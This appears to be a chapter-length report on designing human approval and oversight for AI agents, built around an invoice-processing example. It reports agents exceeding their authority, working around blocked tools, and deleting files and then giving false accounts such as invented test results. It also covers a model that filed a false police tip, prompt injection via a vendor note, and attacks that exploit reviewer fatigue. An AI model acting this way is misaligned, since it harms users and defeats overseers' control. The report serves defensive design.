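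Even spacing is best only when the steps and the checks are alike. In another calculation by Zhou and colleagues, four steps in the middle of the task failed 25% of the time and the rest 5% or 10%, and the best schedule had more checks among those four. When steps were alike, the task took only slightly longer with randomly placed checks than with the calculated schedule, provided the average number of checks was right.

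Checks should also come earlier if each one takes longer than the last. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that writes a document or builds a web page while a person periodically reviews everything so far. They prove, under their assumptions, that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on. Early reviews are quick because there is little to read, and the agent learns from them what the person wants before it has written much.

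In the experiments, language models played the agent, the reviewer and the judge of quality. Each task had ten stages and up to three reviews. For web pages, reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave an average quality of 7.74 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for nearly even spacing and 6.58 for reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. The test covered only ten pages, so the small advantage over even spacing could be chance. For the related-work sections of 40 research papers, the quality scores barely differed (4.86 to 5.06), but the reviewer had to read 60% more text with late reviews than with the best-scoring schedule.

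This applies to work that a reviewer has to reread as a whole, such as the agent's final report. But the clerk who checks invoice matches can look at only the new ones, so later checks need not take longer than earlier ones.

### A reviewer who gets tired

None of these schedules includes *a*, the attention that one check takes from the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates its effect on a reviewer who approves an agent's actions. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

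The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of *C* requests and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *ℓ* is:

reliability(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 50, for example, reliability falls to 60% at request 70 and to its minimum of 20% at request 90. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the tired reviewer approves it.

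| Capacity (*C*) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending less. But when Turan assumed that the reviewer never tired and that allowing a catastrophic action was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send almost everything.

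Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data about people, so a company can't use the simulation to work out how many requests its clerk can handle. Turan acknowledges this, and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier work, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). The one measured decline for agent approvals, among Anthropic's testers, starts at about 17%, while Turan's curve starts at 100%, so there is far less attention to protect.

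The result also depends on how well the guard tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the guard chose at random, sending more actions to the reviewer would always stop more of the dangerous ones, because even the exhausted reviewer in the simulation catches 20%. Asking less often helps only if the requests the guard removes are mostly harmless, so the simulation doesn't support reducing requests at a company that can't sort its agent's actions reliably.

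An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. Under a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it succeeded as often as under the cautious policy. In the invoice task, a dishonest supplier could submit dozens of small bills with trivial discrepancies that each produce a request, then submit a fraudulent bill. The harness could guard against this by grouping all of one supplier's discrepancies into a single request.

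## Reviewing the plan before work begins

A rule in the plan can apply to all 300 invoices, while a step in the middle of the task usually concerns only one. If the plan is to pay every invoice that matches an order, the agent will pay all of them, including those for undelivered goods. The clerk can correct that rule with one sentence before work starts. Correcting it later means matching the invoices again or asking a supplier for money back.

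Plans are also short enough to read. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which a person and a group of agents agree on a plan before the agents act. On three of the four benchmarks tested, the median plan had two steps.

A better argument for plan review is that the user knows things the agent can't find out. Wang and colleagues point out that the right response to a request can depend on who is asking and why, and that no model can supply facts the request leaves out. They cite research in which agents that could ask for clarification completed up to 74% more tasks than agents that couldn't, though the average gain was smaller.

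Sometimes the request is clear and only the method is wrong. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one. Similarly, the clerk in the invoice task may know that two suppliers number their invoices the same way, and add a rule that the supplier's name must match too. This rule could prevent the mistake at step 31, even though nobody could see that mistake by reading the plan.

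### How a plan review works

Magentic-UI first asks the user a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly or describe a change for the system to make. The agents start only when the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a computer program could express more, but Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language because users find it easier to follow.

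Claude Code has a similar plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent explores the files and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves it. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what is wrong. One approval option lets the user review each edit, while another leaves the checking to the automatic classifier. With a single click, the user therefore approves the plan and decides how closely anyone will watch the agent carry it out. A user who likes the plan may give the second decision little thought.

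Not every task needs a plan review. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for another coding agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renaming. If an agent renames a file incorrectly, changing the name back takes less time than reviewing a plan would have.

Between the brief and the plan, the invoice company could have the agent list its assumptions and the outcomes it must avoid. For example, the agent might assume that a price difference of up to 2% still counts as a match, and rule out any payment to an account that was not on file last month. The clerk can judge both without understanding the agent's method. The agent then shows its plan, the clerk corrects it, and the agent waits for approval of the corrected version.

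### An experiment with 248 people

The most detailed evidence on whether people improve the plans they review is discouraging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed how 248 people recruited online supervised an assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. About half could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the assistant's plan before work began. Independently of that, about half could correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

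The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones. They rated plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered every requirement with all necessary details. The table averages results across the groups that could and could not edit plans.

| Task | Plan quality without editing | Plan quality with editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
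|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.35 | 0% | 11% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 75% | 70% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.8 | 43% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 4.55 | 92% | 78% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.7 | 94% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.65 | 15% | 12% |

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it missed the second. Splitting the step solved the problem, but nearly nine in ten people who could have split it still ended with a wrong result.

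Editing made all three correct plans and one of the flawed plans worse. The effect on the results was clearest in the alarm task. He et al. don't identify which edits were responsible, but participants used the delete button 394 times, added a step 183 times and split one 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, and they may have removed details the assistant needed.

The participants also said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in every group, so being able to edit made no overall difference. Because three plans were good and three were flawed, someone who trusted every plan would also score 50%. The 127 people who could not edit distrusted flawed and good plans at about the same rate, roughly 13%.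 One participant, who had mostly left the plans alone, explained that "they looked fine".

Involving people during execution helped on the Japan trip task, where the plan was correct but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. When people could fix individual actions, the share of correct results rose from about 5% to 23%, excluding cases in which editing had made the plan worse. That share did not clearly increase on the other five tasks.

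A correct plan often didn't lead to a correct result. In 717 cases the assistant started with a plan rated 5, and in 235 of them, about a third, the result was still wrong. Nearly half of these failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as a date or an amount, and nearly all the rest occurred because the assistant didn't produce a valid action. The invoice agent could have an excellent plan and still put the wrong account number into a payment, so single actions may need separate approval.

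### How much of this still applies

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than those of late 2026, so its failure rates are obsolete. The findings about people will probably remain valid longer. Better models could even make harmful edits more common, because more of the plans that people edit will already be correct.

A more serious limitation is that the participants were reviewing plans for tasks that weren't their own. They had the same task description as the assistant, so they couldn't add private knowledge of what the user meant, and that knowledge is the best reason to ask the user. The experiment mainly tested how well they caught mistakes. A clerk who reviews a plan for their own company's invoices might do better.

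A test by Mozannar and colleagues gives some idea of how much a user's knowledge can help. A language model played the user on 162 research questions, with extra information about each one, including a solution plan written by a person. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 30.3% without a user to 51.9%. But the simulated user also helped during the work, and supplied an answer itself when the agents had none. Few people reviewing a plan would already have a solution, so the gain from reviewing an ordinary plan is likely to be smaller.

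He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to fix plans that could contain errors. Ten preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Advanced tools for merging steps or rewriting part of a plan reduced effort, but people made slightly better plans with the basic tools. Later in the sessions, tired participants began to accept plausible results without checking them. The study had no comparison group that left the plans unchanged, so it can't show whether reviewing them helped.

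The same researchers tested how well a model revises a plan when the user's comment is correct. They took working plans for arithmetic problems, deliberately broke them and told the model how to fix them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the revised plans led to the right answer. When it rewrote only the faulty part without seeing the rest, 55% did. A clerk who asks for a change therefore needs to see the new version before approving it, even if the request was clear.

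These results favour asking people for what they know. The invoice company could ask its clerk whether to pay for partial deliveries, and let the agent decide the order of the matching steps. None of these studies compared such questions with letting people edit the plan freely, but questions avoid the deletions that may have spoiled good plans. Several people who tried Magentic-UI also wanted it to ask more questions when a task was vague.

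### What a 39% rejection rate shows

Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code for their own work reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This gap suggests that many users read plans and think about them.

The fact that users reject some plans doesn't show that they reject the right ones. In Claude Code's menu, rejecting a plan means continuing to plan, so a user who spots a dangerous step and one who wants a different file name may choose the same option. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI and found that they often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Such edits are useful, but they aren't evidence that the original plan was faulty.

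Drafting in several rounds also raises the rejection rate. If users reject 39% of plans at every round, they see an average of 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6, versions for each one they accept. A rejection may therefore be a normal part of writing a plan together. Users who choose plan mode have also often decided beforehand that the task needs discussion, whereas permission requests can interrupt them at any moment.

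Careful and careless users could reject plans at the same rate, so measuring their accuracy would require deliberately adding errors to the plans. Approval rates for single requests have the same limitation.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Even a careful approval can lose its value if the agent then departs from the plan, a problem known as plan drift. The plan is only part of the information an agent uses to choose each action. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent, most of them with some version of a standard plan for fixing bugs: find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, correct the code and check the correction. The paper suggests that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models tested.

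*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents followed plans they had written themselves. A program checked whether each agent carried out its steps in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents followed their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. One model followed 59% of its web plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with more than ten. The study tested fairly small open models from 2026, so the strongest agents may do better.

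Drift from the plan can be sensible, though. In the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, because the plan made them write a test, which they got wrong and then kept trying to pass. Overall, agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Forcing the invoice agent to follow a bad matching rule exactly would not improve its work.

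Exceeding the user's permission is more worrying than changing the order of steps. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for useful background. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to take these shortcuts, yet the models that completed at least 90% of the tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of their runs.

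The researchers designed the temptations, so these figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Some of the limits were unstated professional norms. But overstepping was mostly avoidable, since at least one run succeeded within the limits for 86% of the tasks analysed.

### Approving limits as well as steps

Cao and colleagues divide an agent's authority into data, tools, scope and time, which makes a useful template for a plan. The steps can then change without giving the agent more authority. The clerk could approve these limits together with the invoice plan:

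| Limit | What the clerk approves | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | This month's invoices, the related orders and delivery notes, and the supplier file | Blocks payroll, mailboxes and other records |
| Tools | Free use of the working copy, and emails to addresses in the supplier file | Holds payments and deletions, and refuses other tools |
| Scope | Payment in dollars for delivered goods, with the same supplier on the invoice, order and delivery note | Compares the three documents before adding a payment to the batch |
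| Time | Permission until the final report, or for two days at most | Withdraws the agent's access |

The harness can enforce these limits even if the agent forgets the plan. The scope rule would also stop the mismatch at step 31, because the invoice and the order belong to different suppliers. The harness could not enforce a vaguer instruction, such as "match invoices carefully", because it would have nothing to compare.

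The time limit prevents permissions for one job from carrying over to the next. Permissions that are too broad can cause harm even within one job. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. The agent's settings had allowed it to change live systems during development work.

### Asking again when the plan changes

In Magentic-UI, the agent that directs the others regularly checks whether the plan still works. If it decides to replace the plan, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. This handles unforeseen obstacles. Most of *Magentic-UI*'s test users changed something about the plan while the agents worked, and the test users appreciated it when the system adapted to errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that some users of the system changed their plan after seeing a first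 "final" answer, so users may not know everything that matters at the start.

Asking for approval again after every change would bring back approval fatigue. Three of the 12 people in Mozannar and colleagues' study found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it. The invoice company could require renewed approval only for changes to which invoices get paid, who receives a message, what the agent deletes, or which data and tools it uses. Matching the invoices in a different order would not require it. If the clerk requested the change, a program could compare the old and new plans and ask for approval again only if something else had changed.

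An agent may still depart from the plan without detecting it. It won't then request a new approval, so something else has to compare its actions with the plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, a system that monitors a coding agent for signs that it is departing from the plan and corrects it during the run. LivePlan improved compliance mainly by getting agents to complete more of the required phases and to do them in the right order.

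Steering is a reasonable response in a working copy, where a false alarm costs little. Before a payment, the harness should stop the agent. A single compliance score can't make that distinction, as the measure used by Liu and colleagues shows. It multiplies three fractions and takes the cube root:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. Suppose the invoice plan has four phases, which are matching the invoices, listing the doubtful ones, paying and reporting. The agent skips the listing phase but adds a phase of its own. Coverage and order are both 3/4, fidelity is 4/5, and the combined score is about 0.77. The score would be the same whether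 the extra phase was tidying a spreadsheet or deleting supplier records.

The harness therefore needs to check each action against the approved limits, even when the run as a whole follows the plan. When the agent reaches the foreign bills at step 20, the scope rule keeps them out of the payment batch because they aren't in dollars. The agent can set them aside, finish matching the others and send the clerk one question about all the foreign bills, with a proposed exchange rate. The clerk's answer becomes a new rule in the plan, and the harness applies it to those bills.

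## Approving irreversible actions

The limits the clerk approves with the plan hold back payments and deletions because someone already knew these were dangerous. The agent may also take actions that nobody thought to list. The company therefore needs a way to sort all actions, including unfamiliar ones, and must then decide which ones a person should look at.

### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

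The company can sort most actions by answering four questions. It should answer them for the worst mistake the agent could plausibly make, because the usual case is almost always harmless.

1. Recoverability: what would it take to restore the earlier state, and has anyone here ever done it?
2. Size of loss: what would it cost if the recovery failed?
3. People affected: does the harm stay inside the company, or does it reach suppliers, staff or strangers who never agreed to the risk?
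4. Time left: how long does the chance to reverse the action last, and would anyone notice the mistake before then?

The last question is easy to overlook. An action is reversible in practice only if:

time to notice + time to respond < time during which reversal is possible

Nobody knows in advance how long a mistake will take to come to light, so it helps to estimate the chance *r* that someone reverses it in time:

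remaining loss = *r* × (cost of reversing) + (1 − *r*) × (full loss)

This is the figure to use for *L* when calculating the value of a check before the action. If *L* is small and falls only on the company, the agent can proceed and the harness can log the action. If *L* is large or falls on outsiders, the harness should hold the action. If nobody can answer one of the four questions, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible until somebody can.

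### Four hard cases

| Action | Recovery | Worst plausible loss | People affected | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a supplier | A correction repairs a false statement, but not a disclosure | Leaked bank details | The recipient and anyone the email is about | None |
| Deletion with a backup | Restoring the records | Loss of records the law requires | Mainly the company | Until the backup expires |
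| Public post | Removing the post, but not copies of it | Hard to put a limit on | Anyone | Until somebody copies it |
| Payment that the bank can recall for an hour | Recalling it | The amount paid | The company and the payee | One hour |

An email can't be unsent, but the risk depends mostly on what it contains and who receives it. If the invoice agent asks a supplier to confirm a delivery date, the worst outcome is probably a confused reply. But the agent could use the same tool to send a spreadsheet of every supplier's bank details. The company could let the agent send short messages to addresses already on file, and hold any email with an attachment or a new recipient for approval.

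Deleting duplicate records is reversible only if the backup contains those records, the agent can't delete the backup, and someone has recently restored something from it. Last night's backup doesn't contain an invoice that arrived this morning. Backups also expire. If the company keeps them for 30 days, it can't use them to restore records that nobody looks for until an audit months later.

Publishing a post, like sending an email, is an irreversible action, even though the post can be deleted later. Anyone can copy it within seconds, and the company has no way of knowing who did.

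The payment is the most awkward case because its reversibility depends on the mistake. If the clerk checks the bank account once a day, *r* is close to zero and the recall period is almost no help. A program could instead compare every outgoing payment with the approved list within five minutes and recall any that differ. For a wrong account number, *r* might then be 90%, so a $3,000 error would leave an expected loss of about $300, ignoring the cost of the recall. For the mismatch from step 31, *r* would still be near zero because that payment is on the approved list.

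### Why the tool's name is a poor guide

An agent can do the same thing with different tools, so marking some tools as dangerous and the rest as safe isn't enough, though it would be much simpler. Many products do roughly this by matching the text of a command against a list. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that such filters had contributed to 52 of its 290 reports of agents misusing files. A filter that blocks rm, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a line of Python. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's file tools didn't apply to the commands it ran through the shell.

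A permitted command can also affect the wrong files. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because the shell expands "~" to that directory's path.

Office software has the same problem. A tool with a harmless name, such as update_supplier, can send money to the wrong place if the agent uses it to change an account number the day before the batch runs, even though anyone can change the supplier's record back. A tool called send_message may only put a note in the clerk's own inbox. A better classification describes what changes, in whose system, and what will later rely on it. Anthropic gives a similar example from programming, in which uploading code is routine if it goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one.

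### Why the agent should not be the only judge

The file-damage reports give reasons to doubt that designers can rely on an agent to flag its own irreversible actions, even though it has more information than anyone about what it is about to do. In 68% of the reports that record how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. These percentages don't measure how often agents overlook damage in general, because people rarely file a report when an agent notices a problem in time.

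The same paper includes a fairer test, for which the researchers built 11 small projects where a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted the documentation. Claude Code, running a model from early 2026, let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. The researchers then had the file system give the agent a list of every file each command had changed. With that list, the agent recognised and undid the damage in eight of the 11 projects.

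In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of deployment. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage was unusually easy to spot. The results suggest that agents are much better at judging an effect they can see than at predicting one, but they may still accept harm that looks like part of the task.

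The agent's own warnings are still useful. The harness can let the agent move an action into a riskier class but never into a safer one. If the agent misjudges a risk, the clerk may then get one unnecessary request, but the action can't skip an approval it would otherwise need.

### Removing permissions the task doesn't need

Asking a person to approve an action should be the last of four defences. Before that, the company should remove permissions the agent doesn't need, make the remaining actions reversible where it can, and screen them automatically. Removing permissions comes first because it works even against actions nobody foresaw and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during the run.

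Instructions are a poor substitute for human approval, as some of the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) show. In one test, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police tip form and claimed to recall "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

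Somebody had considered which actions were dangerous but left out submitting forms, presumably because most forms are harmless. Asking the four questions would have shown that this form was an exception. Submitting a form creates a record in a stranger's system, which the sender usually can't delete, and a false witness statement could lead detectives to investigate the wrong person. There was plenty of time to withdraw the tip, but nobody noticed it. The model sent it on July 18, and the website marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

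Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) recounts another incident, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Other models reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of them "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish the task. A list of forbidden actions will therefore be incomplete, and an agent blocked by one of its items may look for another route.

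The alternative is to block everything except what the task requires. Anthropic did something like this after the incidents, when it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The invoice agent doesn't need a web browser. It doesn't need the company's banking password either, because it can queue payments for other software to make.

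Removing too many of an agent's permissions can backfire, because people tend to turn off protections that keep blocking their work. One user in the file-damage study switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The company should make narrow exceptions easy, such as permission to delete in one folder until the end of the task, so that nobody has to choose between full protection and none.

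### Making actions reversible

Among the file-damage reports that mention recovery, 40% describe permanent loss of at least some data, 29% describe a recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% describe an easy one. The true share of permanent losses may be lower, because people are probably more likely to complain about them publicly. Many of these losses were avoidable, since a computer can easily keep the old version of a file.

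The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that does this for everything an agent touches. The agent's commands run on a layer above the real files. When a command changes or deletes something, the layer records the change and shows the agent the new version, but leaves the original in place. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can go back to any earlier state. The agent can't commit its own changes, so the user reviews them at the end and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

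An agent can't undo reading a password, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files and asks the user for approval, whichever program tries to open them.

Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed a decision from the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Reversibility thus also reduces the number of requests, since there is little reason to ask about a change the user can later discard.

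The invoice company can do something similar with ordinary office software. The agent can mark the duplicates as deleted, and another program can remove them after the next audit. Emails can wait in the outbox for half an hour, and payments can carry the next day's date. These delays help only if a person or a program checks something in the meantime. If nobody looks at the outbox, the supplier gets the same mistaken email 30 minutes later. Delay also slows the work when the next step depends on an answer, because a supplier who receives a question at five o'clock may not reply until the next day.

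Holding changes back also moves the difficult decision to the end of the task. Committing the changes is irreversible unless the company keeps the old versions, and a user who commits 400 changes at once may not read any of them.

### How Claude Code screens actions

Some necessary actions can't be made reversible. A program can examine all of these without getting tired, and Claude Code's classifier is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic, the harness sorts actions before any reach the classifier. It lets the agent read and search files, and make edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It sends most other actions to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

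The classifier is a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's written reasons so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes what the tools returned, because a web page or document may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge the real effect of an action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier must consider what the script does.

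It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons through the case before deciding. The 0.4% false alarm rate and 17% miss rate mentioned earlier are for both stages together. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary actions, but missed only 6.6% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped.

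In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. A classifier could make the same mistake if the clerk wrote "sort out the duplicates" and the invoice agent took this as permission to delete them permanently.

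When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

Anthropic has since added absolute prohibitions. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions. For a few kinds of action where a mistake would be worst, the classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which was the source of most misses. A prohibition is still weaker than removing the permission, because the classifier has to recognise that an action is forbidden.

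The newer version also receives some facts about the situation. Before a command that would discard changes, it gets a list of the work the user hasn't saved to the project's history. The command can destroy a day of unsaved work, but it is harmless if everything has been saved. An invoice company could supply similar facts, such as when the last backup finished and whether a supplier's account number has changed this week.

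### When every step is permitted

Some violations aren't visible in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives an example very similar to the invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the email would disclose the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

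Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. It can also happen without an attacker. If the clerk only has to approve payments above $5,000, nobody reviews a $12,000 invoice that the agent splits into three $4,000 payments because the supplier delivered in three parts. The approval rule also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier.

To detect such sequences, the harness has to remember where things came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, every new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it:

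history(new file) ⊇ history(source 1) ∪ … ∪ history(source *k*)

The new file's history includes at least everything in the histories of its sources. This rule is deliberately cautious, but it isn't enough to identify the forbidden email, since a legitimate file of totals also comes from the invoice rows. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent derived the file. It compares the result with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown".

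In tests without the monitor, two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the harness blocked every action that the monitor classified as a violation or unknown, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with its memory of earlier steps, but only 16 without it.

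The monitor depends on a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers hid part of the record, it identified only 51 of the 80, and blocking unknown cases reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer than approving actions the monitor can already classify.

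### What the approver should see

By this stage, few approval requests should remain. In the invoice task, the deletion has become reversible, and two of the three emails are short questions to known addresses. That leaves one email with an attachment and the payment batch. Because there are only two requests, the company can make each much more informative than an ordinary prompt.

Hossain and colleagues also tested what such a request should contain. They assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Each person made 12 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents or purchases, and half of the requests were unsafe. The first screen, the plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained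 the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and summarized their combined effect in a short statement above the buttons. In the auditor example, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but did not call this a violation.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
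| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. The summary's advantage over the full log is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary, perhaps because a single sentence can't convey such a chain.

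A wrong summary could also make matters worse. A clerk who reads a confident statement that the batch contains only approved payments may not check any further. The screen therefore links each statement to the recorded steps behind it and marks any gaps in the record. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice a false summary.

For the payment batch, a summary might read, "This pays 212 invoices to 94 suppliers. Three of the accounts changed this week." The clerk could then open those three changes. At 33 seconds per decision, two such requests would take about a minute, while 55 would take about half an hour.

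### Why these catch rates don't carry over to rare dangers

Volunteers with the plain prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, so refusing was a normal part of the job, as in Yan's experiment, whereas each tester saw only one dangerous command. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the volunteers were more careful or had a better prompt.

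How common the danger is also affects what a refusal is worth. With the consequence summary, people refused about 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of harmless ones. Applied to 1,000 requests, these rates give:

| | 500 unsafe requests | 10 unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 379 | 8 |
| Harmless requests refused | 71 | 140 |
| Share of refusals that were mistaken | 16% | 95% |
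| Correct decisions overall | 81% | 86% |
| Correct decisions if the person approves everything | 50% | 99% |

In the right-hand column, a reviewer who keeps refusing at these rates is wrong in 19 of every 20 refusals. Most people would learn to refuse less, and would then miss more of the dangerous requests. A reviewer who approved everything would be more accurate overall, so accuracy is a misleading measure when dangerous requests are rare.

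The four screens may well rank in the same order in ordinary work, since people can't act on facts they don't have, but the size of the gains may differ. A clerk who has seen 100 harmless summaries could stop reading them, and might stop reading the longer screens first. Testing this would require the same four screens, with perhaps one unsafe request in 100 and far more than 12 decisions per person.

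### Approving the exact action

Even a well-informed approval is useless if the harness then does something else. *Approval Laundering* (Yang Wang, 2026) shows that this can happen in coding agents without an attacker. In one example, a developer approves a command that saves some changes to a project's history. The project contains a script that runs automatically before every save and adds all other changed files. The agent runs exactly the approved command, but the script adds a file that the developer didn't mean to save. This happened in 9 of 20 runs. Wang had planted the script, so that figure doesn't show how common the problem is.

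Wang's remedy tied each approval to a particular agent, session, tool and set of inputs, and gave it an expiry time. This prevented other agents from reusing an approval. It made almost no difference in the example with the automatic script, because the developer had approved that exact command and only its effect was wider. An approval therefore has to cover the command's effect as well, wherever the harness can describe that effect. This is relatively easy for payments, since the payee, account and amount describe nearly all of the effect.

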